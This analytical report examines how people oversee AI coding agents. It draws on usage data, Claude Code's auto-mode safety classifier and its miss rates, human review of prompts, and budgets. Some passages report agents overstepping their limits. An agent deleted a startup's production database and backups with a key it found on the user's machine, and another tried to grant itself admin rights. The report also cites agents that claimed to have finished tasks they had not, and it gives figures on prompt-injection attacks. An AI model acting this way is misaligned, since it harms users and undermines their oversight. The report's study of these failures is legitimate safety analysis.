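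People had some involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. This fits the fact that approving every step takes more work as the number of steps grows. Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require approval of every action, a position that would also suit its business.

All these figures are from before auto mode became the default on most paid plans. New users who keep the default settings now see far fewer prompts than they would have in February.

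### How many agents do people run at once?

OpenAI's study of Codex, by Johnston and colleagues, measures concurrency more directly. Weekly users of Codex increased more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026. For the week before June 11, the researchers counted the most agents each user had working at once in separate conversations.

| Group | Never ran two agents at once |
|---|---|
| Personal accounts | 63.9% |
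| Business accounts | 67.4% |
| OpenAI staff | 10.7% |

Of the OpenAI staff who used Codex, 28.6% had five or more agents working at once at some point in the week. Most outside users who ran agents in parallel never ran more than two at once.

The measure is generous, because it counts users as running agents in parallel if two of their agents overlapped for at least 30 seconds once in the week. Someone who asked a quick question in one window while a long job ran in another would qualify. About 40% of Codex turns didn't use any external tool, so some of the "agents" were probably just answering questions.

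Users outside OpenAI have been giving Codex larger tasks. Johnston and colleagues used an AI classifier to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of active personal users who made at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. The estimates come from a 0.1% sample of personal accounts whose owners had allowed OpenAI to train on their data.

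Some of that increase could come from people making more requests overall. If one request in 500 is that large, someone who makes 10 requests a month has a 2% chance of making at least one large request, and someone who makes 150 has a 26% chance. Usage per person probably didn't grow that much, so the typical request has most likely become larger as well. The largest requests tend to come at the start of a conversation, followed by smaller corrections.

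### How can agents work 71 hours in a day?

Johnston and colleagues also added up how long each person's agents worked in a day. For the median OpenAI employee using Codex on June 11, the total was 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile it was about 71 hours, nearly 88% more than on April 7.

A day can contain 71 hours of agent work because the study adds together the hours of agents that run at the same time. Three agents working around the clock would produce 72 hours, as would nine agents working eight hours each. The study counts each turn toward the day it began, so a job that runs overnight counts entirely toward the first day. It includes pauses of up to 30 minutes, such as waiting for a test to finish, but removes longer ones. It also excludes jobs that a script starts, which may be among the least supervised.

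If checking each hour of an agent's work took a person ten minutes, these totals would require 25 minutes of checking a day from the median employee and nearly 12 hours from the employee at the 99th percentile. The heaviest users must therefore be checking a smaller share of the work, relying on automated tests, or running agents whose output mostly doesn't need checking, as when several agents attempt the same problem.

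Daily totals were much lower outside OpenAI, where the median user ran Codex only occasionally. At the 99th percentile, daily totals grew by about 25% for business accounts and 50% for personal accounts over the period studied.

### Will other firms follow OpenAI's staff?

According to Johnston and colleagues, OpenAI's own usage in the second half of 2025 looked much like that of outside organisations in June 2026, with engineers using agents heavily and other departments far behind. By June 2026, nearly all of OpenAI's departments produced more than 90% of their AI output with Codex. Outside organisations may be at an earlier stage of the same change.

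OpenAI's staff also face different costs from workers at other firms. They have no limits on their usage, so they can start an agent whenever it might help. Suppose a run costs $5 and has a 20% chance of saving $20 worth of someone's time. The expected benefit is $4, so a firm that pays full price shouldn't start the run, but an employee who pays nothing will. If the cost falls by 78%, to $1.10, the firm should start it too. Price cuts could therefore make other firms' usage more like OpenAI's, but they would not reduce the time people spend on review.

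Besides their training and experience, many of OpenAI's employees work on systems close to Codex and may use it partly for testing. The study presents OpenAI as an example of what happens when little holds adoption back, and warns that the company is not representative. OpenAI had an interest in the result, and it paid two of the academic authors to work on the study as contractors.

Even within a single profession, a small group currently accounts for most of the agent work. At firms where Johnston and colleagues knew people's job titles, Codex produced 88.3% of engineers' total AI output, but only 26.8% of the average engineer's. The figures differ because many engineers didn't use Codex, while those who did used it heavily.

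### Power users at Cursor

Cursor has published similar evidence. Over four weeks in 2026, the top 10% of its users consumed nearly two thirds of all tokens, according to Hollick, in *The asymmetry of token consumption*. The average user in that group therefore consumed about 18 times as many tokens as the average user outside it.

Heavy users were also more likely to run agents in parallel and to use subagents. Among the most engaged users, 86.6% started an agent while another was already running, and 40.4% did so while at least two others were running. Among users between the 50th and 90th percentiles, the shares were 25.2% and 3.1%. Cursor found the widest gap in the use of subagents, which 81% of power users and 15% of users in the middle band used on June 29. These are among the few published figures relevant to delegation depth, though they don't measure how many layers of agents people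 used.

However, Cursor sorted users into these groups by the number of tokens they used, and subagents use a lot of tokens, so someone who starts using subagents is more likely to be classified as a "power user". The gap links subagents to heavy usage, but it isn't evidence that skilled or productive developers prefer them.

Much of the code that Cursor's users accept from cloud agents comes from conversations in which they returned many times. According to Cursor, about a third of cloud-agent conversations with a single turn in June led to a pull request, compared with more than four in five of those with 12 or more turns. Developers merged 67% of the pull requests from one-turn conversations and 59% of those from the long ones, so roughly 22% of one-turn conversations ended in merged code, compared with about 47% of the long ones. People probably abandon unpromising jobs early, which exaggerates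 the benefit of persistence.

### How much code do agents now produce?

Cursor's own developers have moved quickly toward using agents that work in the cloud. In December 2025 these agents wrote about one in ten of the pull requests that the company merged into its main code repository. The share was more than 30% in February, when Cursor announced a new version of the agents (Nelle and Robbins, *Cursor agents can now control their own computers*), and more than half by July 30 (Hogan and Saripalli, *How we set up our cloud agent environment*). More precise figures of 35% and 56% also circulate, and both come from Cursor's count of its own work.

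If people's output had stayed at 90 pull requests for every 10 that cloud agents produced in December, agents would have needed to produce at least nine times as many to reach half. But the share can also rise when developers move work from an agent on their laptop to one in the cloud, which needn't change how much they delegate. A one-line fix also counts the same as a new feature. Cursor's staff build the product they are using and spent months adapting their code to it, so other firms will probably progress more slowly.

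GitHub reported at its annual conference that agents started more than 40% of the pull requests developers opened across its site in September 2026 (Constantin, *GitHub Universe*, 2026). *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the number of agent-started pull requests as 110 million, about six times as many as in March, when agents started 17% of the total.

These figures imply that the total number of pull requests rose from about 108 million in March to about 270 million in September. Those that didn't begin with an agent also rose, from about 90 million to 160 million. Agents therefore added pull requests without obviously replacing those people submitted, though some of the other pull requests may contain agents' work that GitHub didn't recognise. People can also correct an agent's first draft many times before anyone merges it. GitHub's owner, Microsoft,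 sells a coding agent, so it benefits if people think agents are becoming standard.

Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), an independent index that tracks the traces agents leave in public code, found a lower share than GitHub did. Of the 1,990 recent pull requests it sampled, 17.8% carried an agent's mark, and nearly all of those marks came from Claude Code. The sampling error is about two percentage points either way, which is too small to explain the gap between the two figures.

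The two sources count different things. Amplifying counts only visible marks in public projects, and much agent work leaves no mark. Codex on a developer's own computer, for instance, submits its work under the developer's name. GitHub can probably identify more agent work. The share also depends on the method within Amplifying's report. Across 32 programming languages in October, agents had marked 30.1% of pull requests. The index is safer to use as a minimum than as a comparison of vendors, because it favours companies whose agents sign their work by default.

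### Does anyone review it?

Amplifying examined 268 pull requests that agents had produced and developers had merged between July 30 and August 28. All came from projects that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars, which users give to projects they like. A person other than the author had reviewed 44% of them. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed 68% of all pull requests.

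The sample is so small that the margin of error is about six percentage points in each direction, and the choice of projects can move the result further. Another snapshot of the index, Amplifying's *Autonomy*, gives 55.7% for 230 pull requests. For Cursor's agents alone, Amplifying found human review in 77.8% of cases in the more significant projects but only 35.8% across all the projects it sampled. Many personal projects have only one developer, so nobody else is available to review the work.

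The figures also measure only whether a second person formally took part in a review, so the true amount of checking could be higher or lower. They exclude checks by people who read every line their agent wrote before merging it under their own name, and they include approvals from colleagues who clicked "approve" without reading.

Pull requests take longer to merge when a second person reviews them. In Amplifying's sample, the median merge time for pull requests from Cursor's agents was 1.84 hours with review and 0.64 hours without. For Devin, an agent from the company Cognition, the medians were 1.82 hours with review and 20 minutes without. Reviewed changes may be larger or more complicated, so the review itself may not cause the whole delay. But a team that merges dozens of agent changes a day has an incentive to merge the simple ones without review.

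### Why the heaviest users matter most

The company figures consistently show that ordinary use is brief and that a small group delegates far more. They are less consistent on how closely people supervise, because a short turn doesn't prove that anyone was watching.

| Measure | Ordinary use | Heaviest use |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a Claude Code turn (Anthropic) | 45 seconds (median) | Over 45 minutes at its peak (99.9th percentile) |
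| Length of a Claude Code session (Jellyfish) | 1 minute (median) | 94 minutes (99.9th percentile) |
| Daily agent time per OpenAI employee (Johnston and colleagues) | 2.5 hours (median) | 71 hours (99th percentile) |
| Started an agent while another was running (Hollick) | 25.2% (50th to 90th percentile) | 86.6% (most engaged) |

Claude Code's longest turns nearly doubled in length while its median turn barely changed. At OpenAI, the heaviest users added the most hours of agent time, but lighter users' agent time grew faster in percentage terms. Ordinary users there, in a company with few obstacles to delegation, seem to be catching up proportionally.

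Vendors have good reason to design for the heaviest users, even though the median turn lasts less than a minute. When a tenth of users consume two thirds of the tokens, a product that charges by usage earns most of its money from people who run several agents at once. Hollick writes that these users may offer an early view of how everyone else will work. Cursor would gain a great deal if they did, since its total token use would rise more than sixfold if the other nine tenths each used as many tokens as the average member of the top tenth.

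## What is lost when approval prompts are removed?

Someone running five agents at once gets permission requests from all five. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked before every file change and every command unless the user had changed its settings. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, this was a safe default, but it kept people from starting a large task and walking away. Some users turned the prompts off with a bypass setting, which put nothing in their place. Auto mode uses a second AI model, called the classifier, to approve or block risky actions in the person's place.

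### From an option to the default

Anthropic's *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026* (2026) lists auto mode as a research preview, initially available only on the Team plan. In the first week of June, Anthropic (2026) offered it as an option to customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Hall's *PSA* (2026) reports that it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14. Users who had already chosen a different default kept it, though some saw a one-time prompt inviting them to switch.

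When Anthropic announced on August 7 that auto mode would be the default (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026), it left the mode optional for Enterprise customers so that their administrators could review the change. On September 28, Anthropic made auto mode the starting mode on every plan for sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code. Its current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, confirms this. Enterprise customers therefore now get the automated check in Claude Code unless their administrators set a different default or switch auto mode off. Most of Anthropic's other Claude apps followed in late October on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In those apps, Enterprise administrators get an email before the default changes for their organisation.

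Anthropic also removed a financial reason to keep the prompts. The classifier uses extra tokens for every action it reviews, while a prompt takes only the customer's time. Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for those tokens in August, and stopped charging Enterprise and API customers by default on September 19.

Anthropic has reversed some changes. On October 16 it returned some sessions started by programs rather than people to the older mode. A July 1 release let Claude Code continue if the user didn't answer one of its questions within 60 seconds, which Alders (2026), in *Claude Code*, criticised as a "misfeature". A later July release made Claude wait by default. Since September 23, an unanswered prompt about a dangerous deletion has expired after two minutes, and Claude Code then refuses the deletion. Both timers keep an unattended agent working, but the September one does so without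 treating silence as permission.

### What the classifier looks at

Anthropic's March engineering account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes the original design. The agent could read files and edit those inside the project without review, since developers can undo such edits. A classifier reviewed all riskier actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. It received the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations couldn't lead it to a bad decision. It checked each action against more than 20 rules and assessed whether the user had authorised it.

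In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control, and auto mode caught the mismatch. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue. If auto mode's classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Subagents need an additional check. The lead agent's instructions look to a subagent like the user's own, so a task the user never wanted would appear authorised. The classifier therefore reviews each task when the lead agent assigns it. It also reviews the subagent's record of actions at the end, but by then it can only attach a warning to the results.

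Anthropic had to choose between missing dangerous actions and interrupting harmless ones. In its March tests, a quick filter wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. Adding a slower review of everything the filter had blocked cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic chose to include the review to reduce interruptions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate with the review could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

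In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's words as authorising the action. A request to "clean up" a pull request, for example, doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concluded that auto mode was a large improvement on bypassing the prompts, but "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

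### Do people read the prompts?

Anthropic's case for the new default is that few people review permission prompts carefully. Users approved 93% of them according to the March account and 97% according to the August announcement.

But a high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 97 of every 100 prompts concern harmless actions, a perfect reviewer would approve 97. The classifier itself let through 99.6% of ordinary actions in the March tests.

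The steps people take to avoid prompts are better evidence. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Because experienced users auto-approve more often than new ones, the share of work that reaches a human reviewer is probably even smaller than these figures suggest.

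Making auto mode the default mainly affects people who had left approval prompts on, because people who have chosen another setting keep it unless they accept the invitation to switch. A session that switches from bypass mode to auto mode gains a check and loses nothing. For people who had left the prompts on, the loss depends on how useful their approvals were.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a study environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt was changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

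The totals that Anthropic published are enough to work out the full comparison:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the testers had also reviewed every command, the two checks together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. In this study, removing the prompts would have let through six more of the 1,053 commands. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those that it missed.

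Anthropic attributes people's poor results partly to fatigue. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Part of that drop may be due to who was still being tested, if people who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts. Fatigue can't explain most of the failure, since testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so a stream of small prompts seems to help little even when people are rested.

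The result is too large to dismiss, but it comes from a company that wanted to remove the prompts, and the setting made human review look weak. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose from a deleted database. They also lacked the knowledge that makes a person's judgment useful. A developer may know that the database labelled "test" holds real customer orders, which can't be inferred from the command by a classifier or by a tester in an unfamiliar project. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual.

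An average can also hide a careful minority. If one tester in ten caught 90% of the dangerous commands and the rest caught 5%, the overall figure would still be about 13.6%. Those careful testers would gain little from auto mode. They can switch back to manual approval, which Anthropic's documentation suggests for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. The August announcement also advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But people have to recognize that a change is high-stakes before they switch.

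Auto mode's lower miss rate also applies to a growing amount of work. People missed about 86% of the dangerous commands and auto mode missed 11%, so if agents attempted nearly eight times as many dangerous commands under auto mode, the same number would get through as under human review. Anthropic promotes auto mode partly as a way to leave agents running for hours.

### What happened in real sessions

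The August announcement also compares real sessions from May and June. Anthropic took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data, and had a model grade the harm in each from 0 to 10. A score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a company's live database. The model also judged how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those under auto mode, and the gap appeared at every level of severity.

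These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose 20 of every 10,000 sessions in each mode do serious harm. If, among 10,000 sessions in each mode, the systems flag all the harmful ones plus 297 harmless manual sessions and 813 harmless auto mode sessions, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally dangerous. Anthropic would need to publish the rate of harm across all sessions in each mode, flagged or not, to rule this out.

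Auto mode was also optional in those months, so the people who chose it may have had different skills or tasks. The grading model may also have overcounted harm, mainly in manual sessions, if it gave little weight to deliberate approvals. Someone who reads a prompt to delete old records and approves it on purpose has consented, even without having asked for the deletion, but the model could still have counted it as unrequested harm.

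The same self-selection affects the main productivity figure. Among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, its users produced about 25% more pull requests. But developers who are keen on agents probably choose auto mode more often and would have produced more anyway. A better test would compare the same people before and after their company made auto mode the default for everyone, as Garner Health did for its 550 employees.

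Even if auto mode caused the whole increase, reviewers would have more pull requests to check. A team that kept its total review time the same would have 20% less time for each one. Adobe and the robotics company Nuro use auto mode to let agents finish a piece of work before engineers review it, so they rely on that review for much of their protection.

### Fewer, larger checkpoints

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it changes anything. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts.

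Some of the difference has nothing to do with safety. A developer may reject a safe plan because it uses the wrong library or leaves out a feature. The classifier doesn't provide this useful kind of oversight, because it judges whether an action is dangerous or unauthorised, and an agent can spend six hours building the wrong thing without doing anything dangerous. People sometimes refuse permission prompts for the same reason, so some of the refusals that auto mode removes may have been corrections, and none of Anthropic's safety tests measures that loss.

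The plan figures suggest that people pay attention when a decision is large enough to matter and they can understand it. The tester study compared a strong filter with a weak form of human review, and it didn't include a group that approved a plan or reviewed related changes together. Such a group might have done much better than 13.6%, or it might still have missed the planted command, which would not have appeared in any plan.

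For this reason, large checkpoints and the automated check work best together. The classifier can screen thousands of individual commands, while a person judges the plan, the few irreversible steps and the result. Someone who answers 100 prompts a day at six seconds each spends ten minutes on them, enough for two of the five-minute checks in the earlier ten-step example. Whether removing the prompts makes people safer depends partly on whether they use those ten minutes for better checks or for starting more agents.

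### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree with Anthropic that people stop paying attention to constant prompts, but they draw a different conclusion, that "oversight degrades the overseer". The more work an agent does, the less practice its user gets and the less the user knows about the state of the task, so the user is badly prepared to step in when something goes wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in earlier automated systems in 1983 and called it an irony of automation.

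The user of an agent also has two conflicting roles. A developer who wants the task finished also has to decide whether to stop it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend separating these roles where possible, so that the reviewer doesn't benefit from saying yes. This conflict may explain the tester study's results better than tiredness does, because a person who wants to finish a task has a reason to click "approve" from the first prompt.

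The paper also warns of a feedback loop. Developers often train models on people's reactions, and a tired reviewer tends to approve whatever reads smoothly. If training treats those approvals as successes, models may learn to write confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, which would make reviewers even less careful. The risk is plausible, but the paper doesn't show that this has happened in a coding agent. Auto mode could weaken the loop by producing fewer careless approvals. However, it also produces fewer thoughtful refusals, and Anthropic had used some of its employees' refusals to build the 52-case test of the classifier.

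Instead of removing the reviewer, Mitchell and colleagues want companies to redesign the job. Their proposals include:

- having the agent finish a logical unit of work and present all of its changes together;
- requiring explicit confirmation before a consequential step, with alternatives to choose from;
- asking reviewers to write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation;
- planting known errors to find out whether reviewers catch them;
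- enforcing breaks, rotating people between tasks and having them do some work without AI.

The tester study shows that planting errors is practical, since its swapped prompts were planted errors. Twenty planted errors would usually be enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches half of them from one who catches one in seven. An employer could use such tests to learn whether its human checkpoints work at all. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers might use the results to judge employees instead of improving the process.

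Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns a page for someone to evaluate, while an agent asks someone to authorise an action in the middle of a plan already under way. They also doubt that better explanations will solve the problem, because users rarely study explanations closely and may trust an agent more for having given one. Experienced developers, for instance, sometimes treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, which is also a weakness of relying on plan approval.

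The argument is strongest as a criticism of the prompts. The evidence of lasting damage to people's skills is weaker, because much of it comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays. Anthropic's tester study shows a decline within one session but can't show what happens over months. It also suggests that breaks alone would achieve little, since at best they would return reviewers to the 17% they caught at the start. Proposals to change what reviewers decide on, such as having them review related changes together, look more promising, but they need to be tested directly against an automated check.

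### Limiting what an agent can reach

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the classifier is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent evidence, especially about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to take control of an agent.

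Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to test this, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. That is reassuring about the product but shows little about the classifier, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the same models in bypass mode, so the classifier had almost nothing left to stop. The effect of a check is easier to see in OpenAI's Codex. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% of the time with Codex's own automatic review, a reduction of about 70%.

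Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. A classifier makes a harmful action less likely, while limited access reduces the damage from actions the classifier misses. An agent working on a copy of a customer database can't destroy the original, even with one of the 110 commands that both the testers and the classifier let through. But according to Anthropic's March account, every new capability needs configuring, and many tasks need access to the network or the user's machine, which breaks the agent's isolation. A vendor can switch on a classifier for everyone in a day, but each customer has to decide what its agents can access.

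### Setting the rules beforehand

Some harms emerge only from a series of actions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence. It turns down low-priority meetings, each for a sensible reason, and after some weeks a student has lost all contact with their supervisor. The leader might have approved every refusal, and a classifier looking for dangerous actions would have found none.

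Baum and colleagues argue that approving individual actions can't work as the main form of oversight for such an agent, because there would be little point in having the agent if the leader reviewed every message. They propose that people control the agent mostly before and after it works. Beforehand, the user writes down the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh, and when it must stop and ask. Afterwards, the user looks for patterns across many actions and revises the rules. In the example, the leader would discover the missing student and add a rule that supervision takes priority. People still intervene during the work, at points the rules specify in advance.

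Auto mode already has parts of this arrangement. Users can tell the classifier which systems to trust, add rules about what to block, and require a prompt for particular tools. But the built-in rules come from Anthropic and mostly concern damage and security. A user who never changes them has handed over the choice of rules as well as the individual approvals. In October, Anthropic extended a guided setup that reads a user's project and recent sessions to give auto mode information about their systems. This saves effort, but users can accept its suggestions without reading them, just as they could with approval prompts.

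The proposal also depends on records that people can trust and have time to read. Baum and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported finishing a task when the system showed they had not, so inspecting an agent's own account isn't enough. They argue that people should postpone using a high-risk agent if it can't yet support this kind of oversight. A vendor that earns money from agents' work has little reason to recommend waiting, so the customer or the state would have to make that decision.

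## Do customers push back?

Customers may object to the cost of AI agents, the damage they do, the loss of control or the work of supervising them. Not all of these objections lead to closer supervision. A firm that halves its token budget may still let agents run unsupervised overnight. A firm whose agent has just deleted a database may spend as much as before but require a person to approve every deletion.

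### Budgets after the bills arrived

Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months. Willison (2026) doesn't find this surprising, because Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could predict how popular coding agents would become. Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month per coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026), so someone who uses both Cursor and Claude Code can spend $3,000 a month.

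Other large companies cut back too. AT&T, Meta and Walmart were among the firms limiting their employees' use of AI by June (Constantin, 2026, *Tokenminimizing*). Amazon and Meta also dropped leaderboards that had ranked people by the tokens they used (Landymore, 2026, *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*). Atlassian gave its employees "AI wallets" in July (Human Resources Director, 2026, *Atlassian introduces new 'AI wallets' to employees*), and Microsoft had introduced limits by early August (Moore, TechRadar, 2026, *'Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for'*).

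Accenture's policy sounds the strictest. *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude* (Cox, 2026) reports, from an internal announcement, that since October 1 the consulting firm has paid only $29 a month per person for Claude from central funds. Projects or teams must pay for anything above that. Some employees had been using $500 to $1,000 worth a month, although those on a premium plan still get $250 of usage a week. In a statement to Forbes, quoted in *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026), Accenture denies that it has put a firm limit on access.

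Both accounts can be true, since an employee can still spend $700 a month if a project manager agrees to pay. The policy mainly shifts that decision to the project manager, who can compare the $700 with what the client pays for the work, which is hard to do from a company-wide bill.

A budget may also be too generous to change much. In November a Salesforce memo set monthly budgets of $100 to $1,000, depending on the role, for staff in sales, customer success and services. A pilot team had stayed under its budget, according to Business of GTM's *Salesforce Memo Sets AI Token Budgets of $100 to $1,000* (2026).

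Uber's $1,500 limit would also leave most users unaffected, judging by Jellyfish's report on the first half of 2026. At a typical company, the median user's monthly cost rose from $5 in August 2025 to $81 in May 2026. Across all users in May, the mean was $248 and the 99th percentile was $2,452. A $1,500 limit would therefore have affected at least 1% of these users and, given the mean, at most 17%. But those users are the most likely to run many agents for a long time, so the limit can still affect much of the agents' work.

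### Do budgets shorten unattended runs?

A tight budget makes long runs hard to afford. In the earlier example, a run of 100 steps on Claude Fable 5.2 cost $2.75 and a run of 400 steps cost $23. The table shows how many runs of each length the budgets would cover in a month.

| Budget per person | Runs of 100 steps | Runs of 400 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, one tool ($1,500) | 545 | 65 |
| Salesforce, highest ($1,000) | 363 | 43 |
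| Salesforce, lowest ($100) | 36 | 4 |
| Accenture, central funds ($29) | 10 | 1 |

Uber's limit allows about three long runs every working day. An Accenture employee without a project to charge would have to keep runs short or use a cheaper model to stay within the company's $29 limit.

Data from Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, suggest how much a cheaper model would save. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that frontier models, the most capable and expensive ones, accounted for about 45% of the tokens Ramp's customers used in early September. Those models made up 67.7% of spending that month, so they cost roughly two and a half times as much per token as other models. At that ratio, the 400-step run would cost about $9 on a cheaper model, and $29 would cover three such runs.

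Some businesses told Ramp they set company-wide defaults to reduce the use of frontier models. Others use routers that send only the hardest requests to the most expensive models, according to The Information's *Cognition’s Plan to Limit Tokenmaxxing to the Most Efficient Engineers*. Few have turned to open models, which anyone can download and run. In July, only 6.1% of the firms that spent money on AI through Ramp paid for a platform that offers such models, up from 4.5% in January (Fortune, 2026).

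Vendors' price cuts have also made the budgets less restrictive. The average price that Ramp's customers paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in early September. A budget of $1,500 therefore bought about 1.3 billion tokens in March and 2.2 billion six months later. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that by November the price had dropped another 21% in a month. Total AI spending rose 1.65% in October, so if the two figures cover roughly the same purchases, businesses used nearly 30% more tokens than in September.

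Engineering teams show the same pattern. Their token usage is still rising, although their spending has fallen from its summer peak. The extra tokens may come from more people using agents rather than longer runs, so these figures don't show how long agents work. But they make it unlikely that budgets have reduced the total work firms delegate.

The heaviest spenders have not cut back for long either. Among the top 1% of firms on Ramp, median monthly spending per employee fell from $7,976 in July to $7,205 in August, then reached about $10,200 in October. The group is small and Ramp revises its estimates, so the exact size of the rebound is uncertain. Frontier models' share of spending also rose slightly in October, to 69.5%, so customers are evidently still willing to pay for the best models on some tasks.

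Switching to a cheaper model can increase risk without adding any supervision. In the earlier ten-step example, a firm paid $18 per job for an agent that succeeded at 98% of steps, with one check at the end. Suppose the firm moves to a model that costs 40 cents a step instead of $1 and succeeds at 95% of steps. One check is still the cheapest schedule, at $15 per job, because the firm loses less money when it has to repeat the work. But the agent now takes an average of 0.84 bad actions per finished job with nobody watching, more than three times the earlier 0.245.

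A budget could also make people watch agents more closely. An employee with $29 to spend has a reason to stop an agent that is going in circles, while one using an unlimited company account loses nothing when the agent wastes money.

### Does the extra spending pay?

Firms have more reason to set limits if the last tokens they buy achieve little. Across 324 companies that used Cursor, Jellyfish found that the first 0.7 million tokens per user were associated with about 11 merged pull requests per million tokens. Beyond that, each extra million was associated with less than one. When companies were ranked by token use and divided into fifths, output fell from the third fifth to the fourth.

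Jellyfish then calculated how much a pull request would have to be worth to justify heavy spending. Companies did best in the group that used the fewest tokens if a pull request was worth less than $37, and in the group that used the most if it was worth more than $69. At a value of $15 per pull request, the heaviest users lost money.

The thresholds are less precise than they look, because few firms know what a pull request is worth. The data also compare different companies, so the heaviest users may be working on harder problems or on prototypes they never merge. Jellyfish sells software for managing token costs, which gives it an interest in finding waste. If its cost figures cover only tokens, they leave out review, and twenty minutes of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour would raise the $69 threshold to $89.

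Still, the flattening is plausible, and it fits Landymore's report that a senior Uber executive said AI wasn't producing clear productivity gains for its cost. A firm that reaches this conclusion has a reason to stop its least useful runs, but not to supervise the others more closely.

### What changed after agents did damage

In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. It also deleted the backups stored with the database. The founder wrote that this took nine seconds, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours.

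Railway, a cloud provider, hosted the database. Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog that the agent found an access key on the user's computer and used it to send a deletion command. Because the key was valid, Railway's system treated the command like one from any other program. Railway later recovered the data.

Railway delayed some deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but deletion commands sent by software took effect immediately. It has now extended the delay to those commands, according to Tom's Hardware. PocketOS's founder responded to the recovery by praising Railway's service and proposing that they improve its tools together.

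This is a good fix, but it puts no new limit on what an agent may do without approval. By making deletions reversible, Railway weakened the case for requiring human approval beforehand. The protection also depends on someone noticing the deletion within 48 hours. If an agent deletes a rarely used database on Friday evening, that period ends on Sunday evening, before most people are back at work.

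Amazon added a checkpoint after a failure in December 2025, when a service that shows customers their costs went down in one region of AWS, its cloud business. The Financial Times linked the failure to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Amazon instead blamed "misconfigured access controls" in a statement reproduced in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

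Even so, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Amazon was both the vendor and the customer, so it had a commercial reason to blame the permissions instead of the agent. A second reviewer can help whichever was at fault, and excessive permissions are more dangerous when an agent can use them in seconds.

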